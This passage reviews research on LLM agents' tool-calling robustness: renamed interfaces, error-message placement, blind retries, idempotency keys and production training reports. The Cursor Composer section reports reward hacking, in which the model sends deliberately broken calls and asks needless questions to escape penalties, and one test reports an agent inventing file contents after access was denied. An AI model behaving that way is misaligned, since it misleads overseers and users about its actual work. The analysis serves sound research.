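Agents can also have such habits before they train in the environment. In SQLGym, where the agent answers with a database query in a labelled code block, PIPE changed the label from `sql` to `query`. The untrained Gemma3-4B still used the old label 6.9 times per task, presumably because it had seen it very often in its general training, and its score fell from 9 to 1. After training on the recordings, it used the old label 0.4 times per task in the synonym version.

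### Preferring a name and depending on it

Gu and colleagues also measured what agents do when both names work. They listed each action under its original name and a synonym, and counted how often the agent used each. If the agent uses original names $a_k$ times and synonyms $b_k$ times in task $k$, interface reliance over $K$ tasks is the geometric mean of the ratios between them:

$$IR = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k+\alpha}{b_k+\alpha}\right)^{1/K}$$

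The constant $\alpha$, usually 1, prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means the agent has no overall preference, and a ratio of 3 means it uses the original name about three times as often in a typical task. The researchers ran every test twice, switching which set of names was listed first, to cancel any preference for whatever comes first.

The geometric mean stops long tasks from dominating. Suppose an agent uses one synonym in a short task and twenty original names in a long one. The two ratios are 0.5 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, while their geometric mean is about 3.2.

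In SciWorld, the untrained models scored between 0.22 and 1.08 and the trained ones between 2.65 and 7.69. The highest value, 15.5, came from the mid-sized AgentLM in a version of ALFWorld where PIPE renamed only the labels `THOUGHT` and `ACTION` that structure each reply. That value therefore reflects the model's reliance on the reply layout rather than on the names of household actions.

On WebShop, where renaming had reduced the AgentLM models' scores to almost zero, their interface reliance was 1.00 and 0.93. An agent that uses the names listed first would get a value near 1, because the two orderings cancel. So would one that uses only old names in half its tasks and only new names in the other half. Interface reliance measures an agent's preference between old and new names when both work, so an agent with no preference can still fail the renaming test, where the old names stop working.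 That doesn't explain why these agents failed it.

Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the data. Early in training, its score on the database tasks rose with the original names but fell with new names, and its interface reliance increased. The gap between the two scores later narrowed on the database tasks, but in SciWorld it lasted through all eight passes. A developer who looked only at the score with the original names could easily have picked one of the more brittle checkpoints.

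### What "loose" training means

Gu and colleagues argue that agents learn what tools do when training is "loose", meaning that there are few functions to learn and plenty of data about each. They call the opposite case "high-pressure". Agents were fairly robust to renaming in SQLGym (a single call format) and TextCraft (three actions), but performed worse after renaming in ALFWorld (13 actions) and SciWorld (26). They suggest that memorising strings is easier than learning meanings when there are many actions and little data.

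The wrapper rejected old names in every environment, including the loose ones, and nobody varied how tolerant the interface was during training, so "loose" here does not refer to a lenient parser.

Even the claim about tools and data rests only on a pattern across environments, and the pattern has exceptions. WebShop has two actions, yet it produced the largest losses in the study. The weather environment has 19 actions, yet the trained models almost never called one by its old name. Differences in the amount of data might account for some of this. Testing that would require training on the same environment with different numbers of actions and recordings. The proposed remedies, such as introducing tools gradually or splitting recordings so that each concentrates on one tool, are also untested.

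### Training on many call formats

A more common remedy is to vary the interface during training. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model with several tool chat templates. A template determines how the prompt presents the tools, how the model writes a call and how the harness returns the result. The templates include JSON, XML-like tags, Python-style calls, TypeScript-style interfaces and plain descriptions. The team used the XML-like format partly because JSON requires many escape characters when an argument contains several lines of code.

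To test the effect of variety, the Qwen Team changed the number of templates but kept the amount of data and the training settings the same, so adding templates left fewer examples of each. Performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real code repositories, rose as the number of templates increased. The team plots the improvement but doesn't quantify it in the text or discuss variation between repeated runs, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

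The controls rule out extra data as the explanation, but they don't show how the templates helped, because a SWE-bench score depends on both programming skill and the ability to write valid calls. Testing on a template withheld from training would have measured transfer to a new format more directly.

The team measured format-following separately, on prompts and tool schemas modelled on five coding tools. Qwen3-Coder-Next produced a correctly formatted call between 83% and 98% of the time, depending on the tool. GPT-5.2 ranged from 14% to 84%, and GLM-4.7 scored 100% in one format and 0% in another. A single score for "tool use" would hide such failures. However, these models differ in far more than the number of templates they trained on, and the benchmark comes from Qwen3-Coder-Next's own developers.

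The Qwen Team also found that during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and final tuning, more recordings from one harness improved results in that harness but helped much less in others. Recordings from OpenHands, a harness built specifically for software engineering, transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while recordings from SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands, so the more specialised interface may be the worse one to train on.

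### Training on faulty descriptions and testing on faulty tools

Real interfaces also change in less orderly ways. Users make typing errors, two servers offer tools with the same name, and calls time out. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, collected 22 such disturbances, each based on a documented software problem or a published study, and applied them to 199 short tool-calling tasks. Across 21 models, the average effects were very uneven:

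| What changes | Examples | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Typing errors, paraphrased requests or tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
| Available tools | A second tool with the same name, or a similar but wrong tool | 10–20 points |
| Clues for choosing a tool | A wrong tool whose name ends in `_Fast` | About 40 points |
| Behaviour at run time | A timeout, a rate limit, a rejected login or garbled output | About 30 points |

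Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points to runtime failures, compared with 29.3 for Qwen3-8B.

Zhou and colleagues then tried domain randomisation, a method from robotics in which developers vary the training conditions widely so that real conditions are less likely to be new to the agent. They replaced the clean examples in the ToolRL recipe with about 4,000 that contained disturbances of the first three kinds, and deliberately left out runtime failures. They trained the resulting model, ToolRL-DR, from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and with the same code as the public ToolRL version.

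In the runtime tests, the benchmark intercepts the agent's first call and returns an error. The agent gets credit if its next turn contains the correct call. The public ToolRL model failed 808 of these 1,194 tests. In 53.0% of the failures it made a wrong call, usually to the same tool with slightly altered arguments. In the other 47.0% it made no call and typically told the user to try again later.

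After the randomised training, failures fell to 702, and the share of them with no call fell to 34.2%. Omitted calls dropped from 380 to 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to 462. The net change was therefore 140 fewer omissions, 106 more successes and 34 more wrong calls. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had become more persistent, and the numbers fit that explanation.

The success rates below, which include the original Qwen model for comparison, are each model's score on undisturbed tasks minus its reported loss.

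| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Undisturbed tasks | After a runtime failure |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen model | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Supervised, clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, about half disturbed | 65.8% | 42.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, all disturbed | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The original model recovered from more than a third of the failures. Supervised training on clean examples removed almost all of that ability but barely changed ordinary performance, so a test with reliable tools would not have revealed the damage. Reinforcement learning on clean examples may have done slight harm. Training on disturbed descriptions improved recovery even though it included no runtime failures. It closed about 27% of the gap between the public ToolRL model's ordinary and runtime-failure scores.

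Whether the extra persistence is good depends on the error. The benchmark gives full credit for calling the right tool again after any of its six errors, including a rejected login. An agent that stops and tells the user about a missing permission gets no credit, though that is often the right response. An agent may sometimes be using good judgment when it doesn't retry, and the tests can't distinguish an agent that recognises a temporary error from one that just tries again. Adding cases where the agent should stop would distinguish the two.

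Training directly on a disturbance also helped more than transfer from other disturbances. Zhou and colleagues tested models on misleading clues about which tool to choose. Success was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training on only the wording and tool-list disturbances, and 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading clues. All of these results come from one small model and single-request tasks, so they may not hold for agents that make dozens of calls.

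### Recent agents in several harnesses

Changing the whole harness is a less controlled test than renaming an action, because the system prompt, tools, memory handling and stopping rules all change at once. But it is closer to what happens when someone downloads a model and uses it in their own software.

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model separately in three coding harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands SDK, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. Each score was measured in the harness used for training, so the results show that the method works in all three harnesses but don't show whether a policy trained in one works in another. The higher scores are also slightly optimistic because they are the best reached during training on the benchmark used to monitor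 it.

Du and colleagues provide a better test of transfer by comparing KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, another company's coding model, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model it was built from. KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code, the harness in which its developers report results, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands SDK. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that gains in one harness may not carry over to another. But KAT-Coder also scored 4.2 points higher in OpenCode, so the gain was not limited to Claude Code. With 500 test tasks, differences of three or four points are not far outside what chance could produce.

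Training in a harness can change some habits much more than others. In the OpenHands run, the share of rollouts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. Among rollouts with a failed command, the share that still solved the task rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%. Checking one's work in a particular harness is apparently either easier to learn than recovering from its errors or more strongly rewarded.

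Supporting several harnesses also creates new ways for a strict parser to prevent any learning. In one run by Du and colleagues, all 1,024 rollouts ended after a single turn because the tool-call parser was incompatible.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training one model with reinforcement learning across many harnesses: OpenCode, Pi, the company's own DeepSeek Harness and several versions of Claude Code. The process included some merging of the resulting models. DeepSeek then tested one finished model in eight set-ups, with the same tasks and sampling settings in each. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line.

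| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

Scores on DeepSWE differed by only 1.4 points across four versions of Claude Code, with no collapse like AgentLM's on WebShop. DeepSeek credits the variety of its training data, but it didn't test a comparable model trained on a single harness. The scores might instead be stable because a more capable model adapts better to any interface.

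Familiarity doesn't explain the ranking well either, since OpenCode and Pi were used in training and came near the bottom. The two best set-ups give the agent a single command-line tool, which leaves few names and fields to get wrong. But they also differ from the others in many other ways.

### Variety and strictness are different variables

Most of these experiments varied what the interface looked like, not how much deviation it tolerated. A harness can offer twenty formats and enforce each one exactly, or offer one format and silently repair every mistake. Variety could teach an agent to read the current schema instead of relying on remembered names, but strictness determines whether ignoring that schema has consequences. An agent trained on twenty formats with silent repair might learn to switch names and still add stray fields, like those Ronacher saw in Claude's edit calls.

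Some of the best results combine varied interfaces with strictness about malformed calls. The Qwen Team used many templates, but it also removed recordings with malformed calls and, in reinforcement learning for software engineering, penalised the tokens of invalid calls. Its experiment on the number of templates isolates the effect of variety, but the final model's good format-following could owe as much to the cleaning and the penalty. DeepSeek's model did very well in Mini-SWE, which requires a tool call on every turn and a special marker to finish, so strict harnesses don't necessarily hurt performance.

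Xi, Guo and colleagues come closer to comparing strict and lenient training in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five environments and tested them in all five. ALFWorld, TextCraft and the question-answering environment SearchQA validate actions strictly, while WebShop and the grid world BabyAI do not. The 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 50.7 points in the training environment but only 3.3 in the others. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 41.5 and 3.4.

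Xi and colleagues blame strict validation and sparse feedback for weak transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid action, which does little to help an agent correct itself. But TextCraft is strict too, and both models improved there after training in any of the other four environments. Strictness alone therefore can't explain the weak transfer, and the poor feedback or the knowledge the tasks require may matter more.

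Training in the strict environments had no consistent effect on transfer either. The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 5.2 points in other environments after training in a strict environment and 0.8 after training in a lenient one. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average gains were 3.0 points for strict environments and 3.8 for lenient ones.

BabyAI accounts for much of that reversal. It lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues suspect that agents come to depend on the list, much as the μRTS agents depended on their mask. After training on BabyAI, the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list doesn't harm every agent trained with it.

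## Experiments that change the interface and leave the model fixed

Training environments such as ALFWorld and BabyAI differ in so many ways that the effect of their error messages is hard to isolate. With a trained model held fixed, a researcher can change one message, rerun the same tasks and attribute any difference beyond chance to that change.

Experiments that change only the interface show how a trained model reacts to it, but not what the model would have learned by training on it. A model that ignores detailed error messages might learn to use them if doing so earned more reward, and one that copes well with a bare "Error" may have learned to do so from other training. The results still matter for training because they describe the starting policy, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that this policy sometimes produces.

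### Edit commands, syntax checks and schemas

John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *SWE-agent* (2024). They gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands for searching, viewing and editing code, and tested it on 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench. Without an edit command, the model had to change files through the ordinary command line and solved 10.3% of the tasks. With a command that replaced a range of lines, it solved 15.0%. This rose to 18.0% when the command also rejected edits that would break the file's syntax and showed the model the error.

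The stricter interface probably helped because it refused broken edits, which would otherwise have stayed in the file and caused confusing failures later. The gain was only nine tasks, though, and refusals didn't always lead to a repair. An attempted edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after one failure. Some of that drop may be because the edits that failed were harder.

Newer models' average scores seem to depend less on special commands. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) compared six sets of tools that gave an agent much the same abilities. One was a plain command line, and another added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing. Three models attempted 65 repair tasks ten times with each set. Each model's success rate was similar across all six.

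The simple tools made success more repeatable. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, the estimated chance of solving a task in all nine attempts rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. The two stronger models gained between one and three points on this kind of measure. Consistency can improve without a change in the average success rate. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and an agent that solves each task half the time both average 50%, but the second has only a 0.2% chance of solving a given task nine times in a row.

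In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested the effect of the schema itself. They generated a prose description and a JSON schema of each tool from the same list of rules, so both contained the same information. A third version combined the schema with structured error messages about the field at fault. The pilot used one model, a compressed Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on eight software-diagnosis tasks with limits of 3 to 12 steps.

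Invalid calls fell from 5.39 per run with prose to 3.72 with schemas, but valid but useless calls rose from 0.93 to 3.03, and no run solved a task in any condition. The step limit averaged seven, so the model wasted nearly all its steps either way. Adding structured error messages produced the same averages as the schema alone. Because the model couldn't do the tasks, this pilot is a poor test of whether better messages help, and it only supports the claim that schemas reduce invalid calls.

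### How a failed call invites its own repetition

Most harnesses leave a failed call in the conversation and put the error message after it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that this record makes small models more likely to repeat the call. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test stopped a task just before a call and supplied a slightly damaged version of the correct one, such as one with a missing argument or a badly formatted date. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write the damaged call, before and after that call's failure appeared in the conversation.

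The record puts the exact text of the call in the model's context, where the model can copy it, and it also adds the information that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan tried a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. Let $L_0$ be the log-probability of the failed call before any attempt, $L_n$ its value after the call and a neutral reply, and $L_e$ its value after the call and the error. Then

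$$L_e - L_0 = \underbrace{(L_n - L_0)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{(L_e - L_n)}_{\text{meaning}}$$

If error messages worked as intended, the meaning term would be negative and large enough to outweigh the copying term. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying contributed +9.9 and meaning +4.0, so the error message made repetition even more likely, perhaps because it mentioned the tool and the argument again. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the increase. Gumaan also tested three of the models on faulty Python programs with real interpreter errors. In that test, the meaning term was slightly negative on average, but the copying term was far larger.

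The increase was large enough to affect behaviour. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of tests on average, compared with none before the failure. The rate ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

Gumaan then varied the record for two of the models. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the failed call, compared with the usual record. A change of −1 makes the call about 2.7 times less likely.

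| Change to the record | Effect on the failed call |
|---|---|
| Shorten the error to a category name | −0.28 |
| Add the tool's signature and a hint about the fix | −0.20 |
| Instruct the model not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
| Quote the failed call inside the error message | +0.71 |
| Record a second failure of the same call | +3.33 |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | −16.37 |
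| Replace the call and the error with "[attempt 1 failed]" | −18.62 |

The first three effects are too small to distinguish from zero, which is strong evidence against the view that clearer messages are enough to stop blind retrying. If the text of the call causes the retrying, a better explanation next to that text can't do much to prevent it.

This comparison measures only how likely the model is to repeat the failed call. A hint that does little to stop repetition may still help the model write the right call when it tries something new, whereas "[attempt 1 failed]" contains no clue about the fix. Other evidence on wording is mixed. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment by Ray and Goyal in which feedback that listed acceptable alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. They also cite work on database queries in which raw error messages did about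 as well as more detailed feedback.

### Less repetition without more success

Gumaan tested whether these changes helped with whole tasks by running Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks with up to six steps each. The agent always chose the most likely next token.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Attempts that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
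| Usual record and "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description in place of the failed call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Failed calls blocked during generation | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and blocking | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed attempt made repetition much worse because it restored the conversation that had produced the failure. An agent that always picks the most likely token will then write the same call again. Reinforcement learning samples tokens at random, which should weaken this effect.

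The description and the blocking reduced repetition but didn't help the agent solve more tasks. The instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, although it had no clear effect on repetition. Gumaan doesn't have an explanation for this, and 24 tasks with one model are too few to settle it. About 18% of the agent's actions were also prose where the harness required a call, and no change to the error record would fix those.

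Counting only exact repeats also understates blind retrying. In one task, the agent sent `write_file` with the invalid argument `content=str(54.6806)` five times under the usual record. With repeats blocked, it kept the invalid argument and added a new one called `error`, containing words copied from the error message. None of these calls counted as an exact repeat, but the changes were unrelated to the fault.

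The copying effect seems to weaken as models grow. Within each family Gumaan tested, the larger model showed less of it. Woo and colleagues applied the same measure to larger models (3 to 70 billion parameters) and found that the failure record usually made the failed call less likely, though it made the call more likely in about 12% of cases. This check was exploratory and used different tasks, so it doesn't show at what size the effect reverses. It does make copying an unlikely general explanation for retries by large models.

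### The same error in a different place

Larger models can have the opposite problem and fail to repeat a call when they should. Woo and colleagues kept the error text the same in their main experiments and changed how it reached the model. The first experiment used 60 made-up scenarios, such as looking up a flight or a parcel, and three kinds of error. The model was supposed to repeat the call after a temporary error, correct it after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent one.

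The error appeared either in the tool result, as usual, or in a note added to the user's message. The note replaced the failed call and its result but restated both. Each version came with or without a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." The table shows the average rate of correct responses across six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters.

| Delivery of the error | Temporary: repeat | Fixable: correct the call | Permanent: stop |
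|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 35% | 47% | 84% |
| Tool result with guidance | 62% | 94% | 85% |
| Note in the user's message | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Note with guidance | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Unlike in Gumaan's tests, the wording made a big difference here. Adding one sentence doubled the share of fixable calls that the models corrected. But the guidance contained the right response, so the result measures how well models follow advice, not how well they diagnose errors.

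The placement of the text also mattered. When a temporary error appeared in the tool result, Qwen3-8B never repeated the call, and adding guidance there raised the retry rate only to 8%. When the error appeared in the user's message, Qwen3-8B always repeated the call, even without guidance. Models may treat text in a user's message as a request to act. That would also explain why the note without guidance made some models act when they should have stopped, as with Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate of correct stopping fell from 100% to 30%.

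Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently from the other five models. With the ordinary tool result, it repeated 98% of calls after temporary errors but stopped after only 2% of permanent ones. A test with only temporary errors would have made it look like the best model. With the note and guidance, it kept calling the same tool up to the turn limit in 55 of 60 permanent failures. Even the sentence "Do not call any tool again" had no effect, but Llama stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new user message after it.

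Woo and colleagues tested that arrangement in a second experiment, with 13 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors with the ordinary tool result, 2% when a note replaced the failed exchange, and 100% when the note followed the exchange in a new message. Llama-3.1-8B stopped after none of the permanent errors when the note replaced the exchange and 98% when the note followed it. For the other 11 models, replacing the exchange worked about as well as adding the note after it on made-up scenarios. A harness that hides failed calls to prevent copying may therefore remove the evidence that makes some models stop.

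In the second experiment, the researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. For both models, keeping the failed call and adding a new message led to the right action 34 percentage points more often than the ordinary tool result did. It also did better than removing the failed call, but that difference was statistically significant for only one model.

### From the next action to the finished task

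A better response to one error doesn't always lead to a finished task. Woo and colleagues built the new-message arrangement into the software that runs the model and added rules that detect errors and choose the guidance. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that inserts tool failures, this system raised the pass rate on explicit errors by 14.2 points for three smaller models and 10.5 points for two larger ones. Most of the smaller models' gain came from temporary failures, where their pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. The system made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, which scores the end result of longer tasks.

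The detection rules gave the right guidance for only about 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A harness that knew the exact fault did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put the guidance in the tool result, where guidance had been less effective. This comparison changes both the accuracy and the position of the guidance, but it suggests that accuracy can matter more.

Unclear handling of a refusal can also lead to something worse than a wasted call. In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that always denied access. With the added note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a result file with invented contents in five. (Two runs did both.)

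### Loops in weaker and stronger models

These experiments set up each failure deliberately, whereas *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,617 errors that models ran into while solving scientific problems with specialised tools. The environment returns detailed error messages, for instance about a missing parameter, so vague messages can't be the main reason models repeat mistakes.

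The median model changed its next action after only 32.9% of errors. When models called the same tool with different arguments, a median of 6.6% of calls succeeded. Switching to another tool or approach worked 15.3% of the time. Identical retries rarely worked: the median model repeated the same action after about 67% of errors, and about 64% of errors led to a repeat that also failed. Most of these retries were probably blind rather than sensible responses to temporary outages.

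These medians combine weak and strong models, but other results suggest the two groups differ greatly. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 tool calls per task and solved 23.4% of tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3%. Across all models, more calls correlated weakly with lower success (−0.18).

Shen and colleagues also measured recovery rate, which is how often a model acted correctly straight after a mistake. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 29% early in a task to 10% and stayed low. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 40% at steps 2–3 to 57% at steps 6–7, fell to 9% at steps 8–9 and reached 63% at steps 10–12. Strong models also got stuck but could recover. Some of these changes may reflect differences in the tasks, since only unfinished tasks reach the later steps. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may loop less.

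A separate training comparison suggests that examples of recovering from errors help. Supervised training on recordings without errors raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 23.4% to 26.6%. With recordings that also included failed calls and their corrections, it reached 30.1%. This fits the suspicion that clean recordings give a model too little practice handling refusals, although success rates alone don't show whether the model looped less.

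Interrupting a loop may not be enough to improve results. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) added a monitor to SWE-agent that detected unproductive patterns and gave the agent a reminder or advice. They tested it with three models on 90 bug-fix tasks. When the agent had followed an unproductive strategy for several steps, the help led to a substantial change between 62% and 91% of the time. Short reminders had the highest overall rate. Yet the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without help. As in Gumaan's experiment, the agents could stop repeating themselves and still not find a better approach.

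### When a timeout hides the result

Repeating a call is riskier after a timeout, because the first call may have taken effect. Suppose an agent asks a service to create a bug report, the call times out, and a search finds no report. The call may have failed, it may still be running, or it may have succeeded without the report being visible yet. Rewording the timeout message can't remove this aliasing if the tool itself can't distinguish the three cases.

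One solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with the request. If the service receives the same label again, it treats the second request as a repeat of the first and doesn't create another report. The number of reports at the end then depends on the agent's next action as follows:

| Next action | First call failed | Still running | Succeeded but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
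| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry without it | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait or give up | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) scored each decision against all three possibilities. A retry counted as justified only if the agent used the original key or had proof that the first call had ended without effect. In the main experiment, the prompt explained these rules and included the original key. GPT-5.6 Luna used that key in all 40 decisions.

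The researchers then added one line with a second key that would not prevent duplicates. With the key labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the original key in 10 of 40 decisions, retried with the wrong key in 11, and left the task unresolved in 19. With the same key labeled "Alternative key string", Luna used the original in 39 of 40. Other phrasings gave a similar contrast, 27 of 120 compared with 113 of 120. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, always used the original key.

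The word "recovery" is a misleading hint, so this was more than a change of style, but Luna had enough information to ignore the hint. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 points less often when "retry" was listed first.

Checking only the final result doesn't distinguish a justified retry from a lucky one, because a retry with the wrong key still produces exactly one report if the first call really failed. If a timeout in a simulated training environment always meant that nothing had happened, immediate retries would earn full reward, and the policy would have no reason to use keys or check before retrying.

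Longer tasks give agents more chances to create duplicates. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Jiapeng Li in which agents could take many steps after a timeout. When the first call took effect late, GPT-5.6 Sol produced duplicates in 65% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key in these cases produced a duplicate. In a single-decision test without a key, Sol left the task unresolved all 128 times, so a cautious first decision is weak evidence of what an agent will do with more steps.

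If a service offers no key, the harness can check whether an action took effect before allowing a retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests this with a Gemini Flash-Lite model on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. At the highest fault level, the check, combined with keys, reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% for activating a customer's account and from 76% to 20% for recording an invoice. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. Success on the invoice task was already 96% without the check, so success rates alone would not have revealed most of the duplicates.

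The comparison flatters the method, because the baseline prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. It shows the cost of a bad retry rule, not how often the model would follow one by itself. In a separate run on the customer task, checking and never retrying did slightly better than checking and then retrying if necessary:

| Method | Tasks solved | Runs with duplicates |
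|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if necessary | 72% | 28% |

The differences between the last two are small, but a retry can clearly do harm even after a check. The check may read outdated information, or the first call may take effect just after it. Li proved that checking alone cannot fully solve this problem. However long an agent waits before retrying, the first call can still take effect later. Waiting longer makes duplicates less likely, but only a guarantee from the service, such as an idempotency key, can rule them out.

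## Reports from production training and deployed tools

Most controlled experiments on interfaces use small models and short tasks. Companies that train agents on real use work at a much larger scale, but they tend to publish what went wrong and how they fixed it, without a comparison run. Their reports show which problems occur in practice but are weaker evidence of what causes them.

### Broken calls that escaped a bad score

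Cursor sells a code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company trains it on live use. Cursor gives users one version of the model, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the weights and runs the new version through its test suites. The cycle takes about five hours.

At first, the trainer discarded every example with an invalid tool call. As a result, Composer learned to send broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it.

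A small calculation shows why this paid. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1, and compare a hard task with an easy one:

| What the model does | Hard task (20% success) | Easy task (80% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a real attempt | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Sends a broken call, which the trainer discards | 0 | 0 |
| Sends a broken call, which the trainer scores as a failure | −1 | −1 |

If episodes with broken calls are discarded, and success and failure carry equal weight, a broken call scores better on average than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. More generally, if a success adds $a$ to the score and a failure subtracts $b$, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$, so larger penalties for failure make a broken call the better choice on more tasks.

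A discarded rollout produces no update, so training never rewards the broken call directly. The broken call becomes more common because training makes real attempts at the hard task less common. Suppose the policy makes a real attempt 90% of the time and sends a broken call the other 10%. The average update lowers the score of the real attempt by 0.054 times the learning rate and raises the score of the broken call by the same amount, because the two probabilities must sum to 1.

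This drift depends on what the trainer compares each rollout with. Under GRPO, the advantages of the rollouts that remain in a group sum to zero, so a hard task creates no overall push away from valid calls. But a live user normally makes each request only once, so there is no group to compare. If the trainer uses one baseline for all requests, rollouts on hard tasks score below it on average and the drift appears.

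Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. For this to work fully, a broken call must score no better than an ordinary failure. If success scored 1, an ordinary failure −1 and a broken call −0.5, breaking the call would still score higher on average than a real attempt on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke its calls "deliberately", but a policy could learn to do this without any intention, as long as it can tell hard tasks from easy ones and loses less reward from broken calls on the hard ones. They don't report how common the broken calls were before or after the fix, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. Still, the mechanism is simple enough that the explanation is convincing.

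### Questions in place of edits

Composer learned a similar way to avoid penalties, using only valid outputs. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a reply without an edit couldn't lose points for bad code. The model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. An edit with a 40% chance of being good averages −0.2 under the scores above, while a question gets 0.

This was harder to fix than the broken calls. Cursor could treat every broken call as a mistake, but it wanted Composer to ask a question when an ambiguous request called for one. Jackson and colleagues report that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but they do not say exactly what they changed.

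Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch in live training than in simulation, because real users complain when the model games its reward. The broken calls don't fit that argument well, because users would have noticed the failures, but the trainer was discarding the examples that contained their reactions.

### Stricter checks in training than in use

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), these sessions use the same harness as the product, with a few intended differences, including stricter checks on tool arguments to encourage more precise behaviour. Some tools are also missing, which makes the model easier to steer. The report includes no measurement of the stricter checks' effect.

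During this training, the model sometimes drifted towards using only the terminal. Strict argument checks might contribute to this form of tool avoidance, because a terminal command is a single string with few fields to get wrong, and using it bypasses the checks in a strict edit tool. But the terminal's flexibility could also explain the drift, and the Cursor Research Team does not identify a cause. The team generally responded to such habits by adding rewards for better behaviour.

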